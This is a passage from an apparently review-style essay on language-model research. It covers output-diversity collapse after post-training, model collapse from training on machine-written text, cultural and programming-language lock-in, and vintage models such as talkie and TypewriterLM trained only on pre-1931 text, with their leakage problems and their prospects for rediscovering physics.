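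If several answers are equally good, the last factor cancels and only the power γ matters. Suppose a model writes metaphors about rivers, thieves and weavers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, these become 78%, 17% and 5%, the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/3. The measured α was about 0.6 and clearly above zero, but the size of the effect in a real product also depends on β, which the developer chooses.

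Raters can't fully explain the sameness, because it appears before they have any influence. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two families of open models after each stage of post-training. Most of the similarity was already there after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added only a little. They also gave base models the opening of a metaphor about time. The continuations varied, comparing time to things ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added before the opening, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of continuations, and OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85%.

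Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. The resulting model still preferred the river metaphor, choosing it 48% of the time. The model picked up the sandwich metaphor only after the example was repeated five to seven times in the data, whereas a single example of a metaphor it already favoured made that metaphor much more common. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining but doesn't introduce new ones. However, the result with repeated sandwich examples is an exception, and commercial fine-tuning uses far more data than they did.

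Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, attribute more of the loss of diversity to fine-tuning data. They followed three versions of OLMo 3 that start from the same base model and used 15 tasks to measure how much the answers varied in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
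| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The fine-tuning answers for Think came from two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader mix of sources. The comparison is not quite clean, because the developers fine-tuned Instruct from the already narrowed Think model, so its smaller loss of variety is a partial recovery. Some of the lost variety was also undesirable. On school-level maths problems, part of the base model's variety was wrong answers, and judges preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

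The two studies' findings are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. The base model seems to have learned a range of voices, including that of a helpful assistant with stock answers. Fine-tuning makes it use that voice nearly all the time, while RL-Zero, which skips fine-tuning, keeps most of the base model's range. The assistant voice may come from recent text, because the web was already full of chatbot answers when developers collected the data for these models. Fortier and colleagues raise a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed the least prompting to converge. They also found that how often a metaphor appeared in the pretraining text didn't by itself predict which metaphor a model would prefer.

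*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the output of some models varies more than the human data they are meant to match, depending on the dataset.

### Which countries models know about

Models should know more about countries that their training text covers well. Hung (2026) set out to measure this in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*. The study asked four open-weight models for figures such as a country's number of AI publications or AI laws in years between 2010 and 2023, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true value. Of 35,880 answers, 71.8% were confident and wrong, and the models admitted ignorance less than 0.1% of the time.

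The geographic result was the reverse of what Hung expected. The models were right on 35.1% of the questions about Africa, 30.2% for the Americas, 28.1% for Asia and 24.4% for Europe. Hung says this is partly because the 10% rule favours countries with small numbers, and gives the example of a model that answers 40 when the truth is 44 and 12,000 when the truth is 15,000. But the second answer is proportionally worse, at 20% off compared with 9%. The rule is also stricter for very small numbers, since the only whole number within 10% of 3 is 3.

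A better explanation is that the questions differ by region. Figures for the computing power used to train AI models exist almost only for a few rich countries, and the tested models answered only 1.8% of the questions on computing power and model size correctly. They did best on regulation, where one question was whether a country had published a national AI strategy and the correct number of laws is often zero. Hung's statistical analysis adjusts for the broad theme of a question but not for the individual question, so the test can't show that the models have better knowledge of Africa than of Europe, or that the expected bias is absent. A more informative test would compare countries with similar true values on the same question. An earlier audit by Hung had a more basic flaw, because it tested a small Llama model on 2025, after its training data had ended.

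### Training on text that models wrote

Developers sometimes deliberately train new models on text written by earlier ones. The Think version of OLMo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million answers from two other models, and training on Gemini's answers also passed on its tendency to question the date. Model-written text also gets into pretraining data by accident, through the web.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and so on. Rare content disappeared first, because each model slightly underrepresents it, and after several generations the text became nonsense. This was an extreme case, because real developers don't discard the human text each time. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared replacing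 the old data with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, the error after n generations is n times the original error if each generation's data replaces the last, but never more than π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original if the new data is added to the old. In experiments with language models, error also kept growing when data was replaced and stayed limited when it was added.

So gibberish is unlikely, and a gradual loss of minority views and styles is a more realistic worry. How serious the loss becomes depends on whether people keep writing text that contains those views and styles. Suppose 30% of people hold a new view, models write half of all new text, and each model sharpens the proportions it learned with γ = 3. The table shows the view's share of new text.

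| Generation of models | People keep their own views | People adopt the mix they read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 5% |

The minority view's share levels off at about half its original level in the first case and heads towards zero in the second. With γ = 1, it would stay at 30% in both cases, so copying the training proportions is not enough to shrink or eliminate a minority view. Something has to sharpen those proportions, as raters' preference for typical text would.

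### Do models hold society's values in place?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known version of this argument. Social movements change how people talk about a subject, but a model trained before the change keeps the older language, which its users then read and repeat. The paper calls this "value lock". A model trained only on pre-1931 text would be the extreme case, but the paper is about ordinary web data. It notes that young men were overrepresented on Reddit, whose links developers had used to choose GPT-2's training text, and that filters for obscene words also removed text by gay and transgender people. Movements that get little press coverage would leave even less text.

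They also thought that retraining would cost too much for even large companies to keep up with changes in language. This now looks wrong, since companies replace their models several times a year, and Claude Opus 5 came out less than two months after the end of its training data. Frequent replacement removes only some of the lag, because each new model learns from much of the same old text, and text that reflects a recent change of attitude is at first a small share of the total.

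*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the idea formally. In this model, people update their beliefs after consulting an AI, and the AI updates its beliefs from theirs. Each side treats the other's opinion as new evidence, although that opinion partly reflects its own. If they trust each other enough, everyone can become confident in a false belief. Simulations in which language models played the people showed a similar loss of diversity.

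They then looked for signs of this in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with GPT models. The range of concepts in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This is consistent with their hypothesis but is weak evidence for the loop, which should produce a slow decline because people's beliefs have to change and then reach a later model's training data. A sudden drop on release day would be expected if the new version simply answered differently or attracted different users.

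There is better evidence for one step in lock-in, that a model's opinions can shift its users' views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Their texts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side. Lock-in would require the shift to last, and the study didn't establish how long it did.

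Developers can also choose a model's values in post-training instead of accepting those of the training text. This clearly works for attitudes that developers think to address, such as open racism, but the dialect experiments show how much it can miss. And if a handful of companies choose the values, a model could hold society to those companies' current views as easily as to the web's views of ten years ago.

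Finally, users can ask for different answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend requesting five answers with their probabilities instead of one, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The probabilities may not be needed, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all possible answers worked about as well or better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts such as one telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. Among answers with a clear central idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. These methods show that the model still contains alternatives to its usual answers. But unless companies build such instructions into their products, they help only people who think to ask, and a user who has never heard of a newer view is unlikely to request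 it.

### New programming languages and frameworks

Software is a good place to look for lock-in because programmers' choices leave public records. A new framework (a ready-made structure for building programs) starts with little code online, so assistants may use it badly or not at all. Fewer programmers would then adopt it, leaving little code for the next model to learn from.

Models favour what is already popular. In *LLMs Love Python*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models programming tasks that didn't specify a language. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of the benchmark tasks. When asked to start projects for which Python was a poor choice, they still used it 58% of the time and never used Rust, a newer language known for speed and safety. Many programmers would also choose Python for small exercises. The results only cover cases where nobody has stated a preference,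 while professional programmers usually work on projects whose language someone has already chosen.

Assistants may also reduce the supply of new text for models to learn from. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Questions about a new framework may never appear in public, because programmers now ask an assistant instead.

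None of this shows that adoption has slowed, and in August 2025 TypeScript overtook Python as the most used language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. GitHub's *Octoverse* report (2025) links the rise partly to AI assistants, since TypeScript's stricter rules catch many of the assistants' mistakes. But TypeScript dates from 2012 and already had plenty of code online, so its success is weak evidence of how a new language would fare.

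Developers of new frameworks can also supply documentation that the training data lacks. In the tests by Ashik and colleagues, including full documentation in the context greatly increased the share of programs that used a changed function and ran. An assistant given the documentation could make an unfamiliar framework easier to try than it was before assistants existed. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could compare similar frameworks released shortly before and shortly after the training cutoff of a widely used model. If assistants slow adoption, the frameworks released after the cutoff should spread more slowly until the next model arrives.

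## What do models trained only on old text show?

Language models trained only on old text, which researchers call vintage models, can write fluently and answer some questions about their own period, but they have shown little ability to reach ideas that came later. The largest, talkie, was trained on text written before 1931 and can write one-line Python programs after seeing a few examples. A smaller model with a cutoff of 1900 sometimes came close to an idea from modern physics but mostly failed. Both models are weak for reasons mostly unrelated to the age of their text, so their failures are poor evidence about what a more capable model could do.

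### Why old text makes a cleaner test

To find out whether a model has gone beyond its training data, a researcher has to know what that data left out, which is hard with a modern model. Such a model can't make a real forecast of the events of 1935, because its training data includes how they turned out, and telling it to ignore that knowledge doesn't remove it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, warn that a modern model's apparent foresight may come from memorized outcomes, a problem known as lookahead bias.

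A vintage model is built without knowledge of later events and inventions. If it correctly describes a helicopter, it worked the idea out, took it from the prompt, or learned it from later text that slipped into its training data. This last problem is called temporal leakage, and researchers can search for it. They can also check the predictions of a model whose training text ends in 1930 right away, unlike forecasts about next year, because nearly a century of later events is already known.

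*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives another reason for building models trained only on old text. Nearly every current model learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote, so it is hard to tell which of their traits belong to language models in general and which come from the web.

### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues released talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights, in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They included no text from after 1930 because later works were still under copyright in the United States. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation.

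The team measured, in bits per byte, how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature. Its predictions got worse for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. All the descriptions come from the same modern feature, so changes in writing style probably don't explain why the predictions got worse.

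Levine and colleagues don't say why the steepest part comes two decades after the cutoff. Many of the people and disputes of the 1930s and 1940s were already in the news by 1930, which would make those decades easier to predict than the space race. Leakage may also have made them easier, since talkie can give some details of the Second World War. The later plateau makes sense because a name from 2005 is no more unfamiliar to the model than one from 1965.

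On standard tests, talkie did worse on average than its twin, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and numeracy. The gap in knowledge roughly halved when the team removed questions that were anachronistic for 1930. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from the mix of subjects in old books and from scanning errors.

Transcription errors make training less efficient. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but the team found that it tends to insert modern facts, which would contaminate a model meant to learn only from old text.

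The most direct test of new ability used computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930. The team showed vintage models of several sizes a few Python functions as examples, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. All their correct programs were either one line long, such as a program that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples.

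In the best example, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding line and changed the plus sign to a minus, which was correct. Levine and colleagues write that this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

It might, but 100 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

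$$1-(1-p)^{100},$$

which is already 63% when p is 1%. A model that copied the line and changed one symbol at random would sometimes land on the minus sign. Counting how often the models made other one-character changes would show whether they preferred the right one. Even so, the models had to pick up Python's notation entirely from the prompt, so the result is a small but real case of using something absent from the training text.

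### A model from 1913

In June 2026, Luo and colleagues released TypewriterLM, a language model with 7.24 billion weights. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, about 98% of it from books that Harvard Library digitized. They made about 2.6 passes over this text, few enough that strict overfitting is unlikely.

They were especially careful about fine-tuning. The usual example answers come from modern people or modern models, and either would bring in modern words and attitudes. Luo and colleagues built their examples in the opposite direction:

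1. They took a passage from a document written before the cutoff and made an answer out of it.
2. A program rejected the answer if it used any word that was not in the passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou".
3. Claude Opus wrote a question to fit the answer, and people checked it for later knowledge.
4. After 1,000 such examples, a version of TypewriterLM learned to write the questions itself, which produced 287,860 more pairs.

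The restriction probably makes TypewriterLM's answers somewhat worse. As a judge, GPT-4o mini chose the answers of two fine-tuned versions of TypewriterLM over those of GPT-1900, a vintage model less than half the size, only 46.5% and 42% of the time. But GPT-1900 was trained on answers that a modern model wrote freely, so the result may only reflect a modern judge's bias toward that style.

Luo and colleagues checked the cutoff using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. TypewriterLM's prediction loss was 1.24 bits per byte on descriptions of events before its cutoff and 1.60 on later ones. For talkie, the figures were 1.14 and 1.61. Talkie's increase is almost half a bit per byte, or nearly 3 bits for a word that takes six bytes with its space. The difference in the 2021 DeepMind experiment was only about 0.2 bits per word, but that experiment used ordinary articles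 and a gap of at most two years.

A modern Llama model needed roughly the same number of bits for events across the three centuries, but 42% more for the 38 events after its cutoff than for earlier ones. This is about the same relative rise as talkie's, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Llama had probably been trained on Wikipedia's timelines, which would reduce the bits it needed for the earlier events, whereas talkie should not have been trained on any of the descriptions used in the test.

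Luo and colleagues also asked the vintage models about each event. They kept 1,744 questions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could answer, and used the same model to judge whether each reply contained correct information that was not already in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Correct on events before cutoff | Correct on later events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
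| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The table shows results for the fine-tuned version of each model that has one. When the judge also required the right year, talkie's score on earlier events fell to 34.5% and TypewriterLM's to 6.2%. Gemini chose the questions, which favours events that are famous now, and some of them may have been minor news at the time. Even allowing for that, most of these models do poorly on events from before their cutoffs. The low scores in the last column are therefore evidence against leakage only for talkie and, to a lesser extent, TypewriterLM, because a model that can't answer questions about events in its training text would also score low on any later events that had leaked into it.

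The language of a test also affects the results. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday activity, and guessing would score 25%. Luo and colleagues kept only the questions on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in 1800s prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

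| Model | Modern wording | Wording of the 1800s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 30 points to 14. If Claude had only made the questions easier or harder, all the scores should have moved in the same direction, but the two modern models got worse while the vintage ones improved or stayed about the same. So some of the vintage models' apparent weakness comes from unfamiliarity with modern English. Modern models also lose accuracy when familiar tasks are written in the language of another period.

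### How later text gets in

An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion weights, could identify the president of the United States in 1936 and list laws from Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. The current version can give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the training text with a program to detect anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. Modern documents can carry a wrong date, and new editions of old books often include a recent introduction or footnotes.

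Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later text to library catalogues, which can date later volumes of a periodical by the year the first volume appeared. TypewriterLM learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which has appeared since 1789.

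The problem is worse when books have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to train a model of classical Chinese on text from before 1840. In the first attempt, a program dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. In the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, it mistook his surname for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given the list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model continued with the name of the reign that began in 1851.

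For the second attempt, Liu had Claude Sonnet 5.5 sort the books by date and deleted paragraphs that contained later names. A search for other signs of later text still found at least four books written after 1840 and 2,741 notes that a 1924 editor had added to a medical classic.

Liu then tested whether the model itself would reveal such text. The test compared the bits per character that the vintage model and a modern Qwen model needed to predict official histories from after the cutoff, which describe events year by year:

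$$\frac{\text{vintage bits}/\text{modern bits, events after 1840}}{\text{vintage bits}/\text{modern bits, events up to 1820}}=\frac{1.326}{0.958}\approx 1.38.$$

The ratio for four modern models, measured in the same way, was between 0.99 and 1.01, so later events were harder for the vintage model to predict. But neither this test nor Liu's other tests revealed the later text that the search had found. In smaller models, adding later court records to the training text lowered the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. The test seems to measure how much of the histories' source material a model was trained on, and a few stray books hardly change that. A sharp rise in surprise after the cutoff, as with talkie and TypewriterLM, is therefore good evidence that most later text is missing, but not that all of it is.

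Leakage mainly casts doubt on a model's apparent successes. If a vintage model seems to discover something, researchers first need to check whether the answer was already in its training text, and outsiders can do that only if the developers publish the text. Luo and colleagues published theirs, and when talkie came out, Willison hoped that its developers would later do the same.

### Could a vintage model discover relativity?

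Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it can discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He regards this as a test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on reporting in *Nature*.

How much a model would have to discover for itself depends heavily on the cutoff date. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and the prediction that gravity bends light. A complete collection of the physics of the time would include all of this, so a model trained on it would only have to complete general relativity. But Einstein wrote in German, and much of the mathematics he needed was in a 1900 paper in French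 by Ricci and Levi-Civita. A model trained on English books, as talkie and TypewriterLM were, might have little of either in its training data.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models could not discover general relativity. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, but Einstein had very few observations that the existing theory of gravity couldn't explain. Deduction works out what follows from given assumptions, and Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do this if given Einstein's assumptions. Einstein had to reach those assumptions by abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis that would explain what one sees. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of that step and thinks they would need a model of the physical world based on more than text.

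The first part of the argument is convincing, since nobody could have derived general relativity from a table of measurements alone. The conclusion is less convincing, because a language model learns from physicists' writing as well as their data, and that writing contains many examples of scientists proposing explanations. The scarcity of measurements doesn't settle whether a model can learn to do the same from enough examples, which remains an open question. Hassabis's experiment could provide evidence either way if the model were strong enough.

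In the best-known attempt so far, independent researcher Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, also known as Machina Mirabilis, on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics, special relativity and general relativity. According to 张, he described to the model phenomena that physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, in which a person in a closed elevator can't tell gravity from acceleration.

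The model mostly failed. It wrote plausibly about physics without grasping how the phenomena were related, and it usually imitated what it had read. Its most interesting answer on the photoelectric effect was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy.

Even this partial success is doubtful. In the 1890s, the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so the model may have reproduced a classical idea from its training text. To match what was new in Einstein's version, it would also have had to state that the energy of each packet depends on the light's frequency. A reader who knows about photons is also likely to notice the one answer in many that seems to describe them.

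The prompts also gave the model a lot of help. The elevator thought experiment was one of Einstein's main steps towards general relativity, so a model that draws the right lesson from it has only made part of the discovery. Even mentioning the photoelectric effect is a hint, because physicists in 1900 had many puzzling results and didn't know which ones would overturn their theories. A fairer test would include many puzzles, most of them unimportant, and would let the model ask for the results of any experiment that was possible at the time.

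GPT-1900 was also too weak for its failure to mean much. Luo and colleagues tested its base version on multiple-choice school science questions, and it got 36.7% of the easier ones right, when guessing would get about 25%. A model at that level would probably fail to discover relativity whatever its cutoff. Hla later trained a version on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905. *GPT-1905* reports that this version can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, which leaves little room for the long written reasoning that helped o1 so much on rare tasks.

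Using modern models in training could distort the results in the other direction. GPT-1900 was fine-tuned on answers from a modern model, which could have passed on later ideas. For talkie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the answers during reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.6 took part in practice conversations. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this affects talkie's behaviour, and report that the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles after this training. They hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

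张 also describes a July 2025 study by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues that supports some of Zahavy's doubts. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of one law of gravity it arrived at a different wrong law for each system. The study shows that good predictions don't require the right law. It leaves open whether a language model could find that law, because this model was specialized for orbits and had not been trained on physics books.

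No one seems to have run the test with a much larger vintage model yet. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it in the summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. Liu's October survey of vintage models lists none larger than talkie. Today's leading models have found new mathematics, but they can't be used for the test because their training data includes relativity.

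### Can modern models write like people of the past?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) runs the reverse test, checking whether a model trained mostly on recent text can write as people did a century or more ago. It uses 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question specifies a context, because two writers from the same year could disagree about almost everything.

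One question is about how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is the one an Indian nationalist historian might have given in 1922. The historian's real answer was that Indians had introduced it themselves, well before Macaulay. One of the wrong answers, from a colonial government report of 1882, credits Macaulay.

The researchers scored the models in two ways. Where a model's probabilities were available, they checked whether it gave the real historical answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. talkie's base version did best, choosing the right text to fill a gap 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a modern Qwen model with 72 billion weights. The modern model did worse than guessing because some of the wrong answers were in modern prose, to which it gave a higher probability. A Qwen model with only 7 billion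 weights improved from 8.6% to 36.2% after fine-tuning on text from the period, so a modern model can learn the style without being trained from scratch.

In the second method, the models wrote their own answers, and the ranking was very different. Claude models judged the content. Separate programs estimated how well the style fitted the requested date and how much it resembled real historical text. All scores are out of 100.

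| Model | Filling gaps | Writing passages | Knowledge | Fit to date | Resemblance to real text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie, fine-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on old text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
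| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

GPT-6 Astra matches the style of a requested date better than talkie does, although talkie was trained almost entirely on old text. On average, talkie's answers sound about 13 years later than the requested date. Its training text probably contains more from the later decades, and nothing in pretraining taught it to match a requested year. Its low score on filling gaps is partly a failure to follow instructions, because the same version chose the right text 37.4% of the time when the researchers used only its probabilities. A vintage model's answers can therefore understate what it has learned, which is another reason for caution about the relativity test.

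The leading models still don't write convincingly. The best score for content was 71.7, on a scale set so that real passages average 90. The models tend to exaggerate how different the past was. They put "thee" and "thou" into novels where they don't belong, and make female characters too pious. In the last column, even talkie's base version scored only 32.6. That version was trained without a modern judge, so modern post-training can't be the only reason machine-written text is recognizable.

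In earlier work, the same group found that readers could tell real historical passages from imitations when they saw them side by side. The group was pessimistic about fine-tuning then, and Liu cites them as arguing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism. The newer results are more mixed. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 raised its resemblance to real text from 11.9 to 88.4 but lowered its gap-filling score by more than 26 points. Scores for writing passages have also risen by 46 points in two years, though developers are not known to have tried to improve them.

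The models use the context they receive. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong contexts, its scores fell by 6 to 14 points. As in the idealized example of dated documents, supplying context can only work for periods that the training text covers.

### Models with a new cutoff each year

Researchers in finance have a more practical use for old cutoffs. Suppose they want to know whether a model could have spotted trouble in a bank's 2007 annual report. A current model was trained on text about the bank failures of 2008, so it might answer correctly from the bank's name alone. A model whose training text ends in 2007 can't do that. Luo and colleagues describe several families of such models, with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. The developers trained them on about 100 billion tokens per year, and the largest has 4 billion weights.

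Having several cutoffs also lets researchers change the period while keeping the design the same. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of this kind for an earlier era, trained on 80 billion tokens. Its models have cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, so a historian could ask the same question of a model from before the First World War and one from after the Second.

*SciTBERT* (2026) applies the idea to science and technology, using papers, patents and web pages as training text. Its models fill in hidden words instead of holding conversations. The developers train each year's model and its tokenizer from scratch, because a vocabulary built from later text could leak information. For example, a model whose data is supposed to end in 2018 should not have a token for "COVID". They also date each text by the latest date it could have been written. That rule would have kept a journal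 published from 1789 into the 1960s out of the training data for a model with a 1913 cutoff.

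## Can a model solve problems unlike those in its training data?

A language model can solve some problems that are unlike anything in its training data, but nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which ones. According to one recent theory, models can't do this at all, but the theory's main argument fails. In experiments, small models trained on narrow data often fail after a slight change to the task, while some large models follow unfamiliar rules almost perfectly when the prompt states them. Researchers still disagree about whether a model can think of a new explanation by itself.

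### The claim that models can't leave their training data

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models can only interpolate, which means filling in between examples they have already seen. In their account, a task is beyond a model's reach if it meets any of three conditions:

- It requires an output outside the range of the training data.
- It depends on causes and effects that the model's learned correlations don't capture.
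- It concerns something that happened after the training data ended.

The third condition is right about events that nobody could have predicted. The first is the core of the theory, and it relies on the idea of support. The support of a probability distribution is the set of everything to which it gives a probability above zero. Kimuya and colleagues apply this to the training data itself, where the probability P̂ of an input x with an output y is simply its share of the examples:

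$$\Omega_{\text{train}} = \{(x,y) : \hat{P}(x,y) > 0\}.$$

The support of a finite dataset contains only the training examples, so any sentence that isn't in the data is outside it, however ordinary the sentence is. If only ten tokens would make sense at each step of a passage, there are 10²⁰ sensible passages of 20 tokens, and a training set of 30 trillion tokens contains at most one in three million of them. A model that writes a sensible new paragraph has therefore left the support of its training data, and models do this all the time.

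If we instead use the model's own distribution, its support includes every possible text, because the formula that turns a network's output into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The support therefore contains a correct proof of every theorem, along with endless nonsense. It can't separate what a model can do from what it can't, because that depends on how much probability the model gives to a good answer.

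Kimuya and colleagues also use a wider boundary, the convex hull of the training data. To find it, one turns each text into a list of numbers, a point xᵢ, and takes all the weighted averages of these points:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i \qquad \text{with } w_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Whether a new text falls inside depends on the choice of numbers. Almost every new text is inside if the only number is the text's length, but every new text is outside if the numbers are the zeros and ones in which a computer stores it. An average of zeros and ones is itself 0 or 1 only if they are all the same, so every text in the average would have to be identical to the new one. Kimuya and colleagues suggest embeddings as one option, but embeddings differ from model to model, so the same text could be inside for one model and outside for another.

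The theory was tested on a short circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. A model of the GPT-5.2 class wrote programs to simulate the measurements, first from a few basic figures and then from the full experimental procedure. In the real experiment, separate noise in the voltage and current readings made them depart from the expected relation by about 0.006 ohms. In the first simulation, the departure was about 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is rounding error, so the program had evidently calculated one quantity from the other. A prompt that asked for separate noise in each reading would have shown whether the model couldn't simulate it or had just left it out.

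The second simulation is stronger evidence of a weakness, because the model had the whole procedure and still kept every voltage below the range where the diodes matter. But this is only one circuit, and the comparison didn't include a human engineer's simulation from the same instructions. Kimuya and colleagues also say that better benchmark scores alone wouldn't show that a model had crossed the horizon, and that a model would need a different design to cross it. That makes the theory hard to test, because if an ordinary language model solved a task, the theory's defenders could always reply that the task had been within reach all along.

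Lin (2026) makes the opposing case in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned, which includes rare patterns, from the samples users usually see, and attributes bland answers mostly to product choices such as a low temperature. Lin also argues that most outputs recombine patterns from many sources without copying any of them.

Kimuya and colleagues also say that models recombine, but they count this as a limit. The two sides disagree about how far recombination can go. Calling a result recombination doesn't settle this, since a new proof also recombines known steps. Lin's most impressive examples pair the model with a checker or with a human who selects the results. The artist Bennett Miller, for instance, generated more than 100,000 pictures with the image model DALL·E and exhibited about 20. Such cases are weak evidence of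 what a model can do in one attempt.

A more useful approach is to change one feature of a task at a time and measure how this affects the model's performance. Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what was in its data, but it lacks the broad training of a large commercial model, whose data may already include the answer.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

One way to test a large model is to change a rule in a task it does well. Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for example by asking GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 36 is 82 rather than 81. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although the method is the same.

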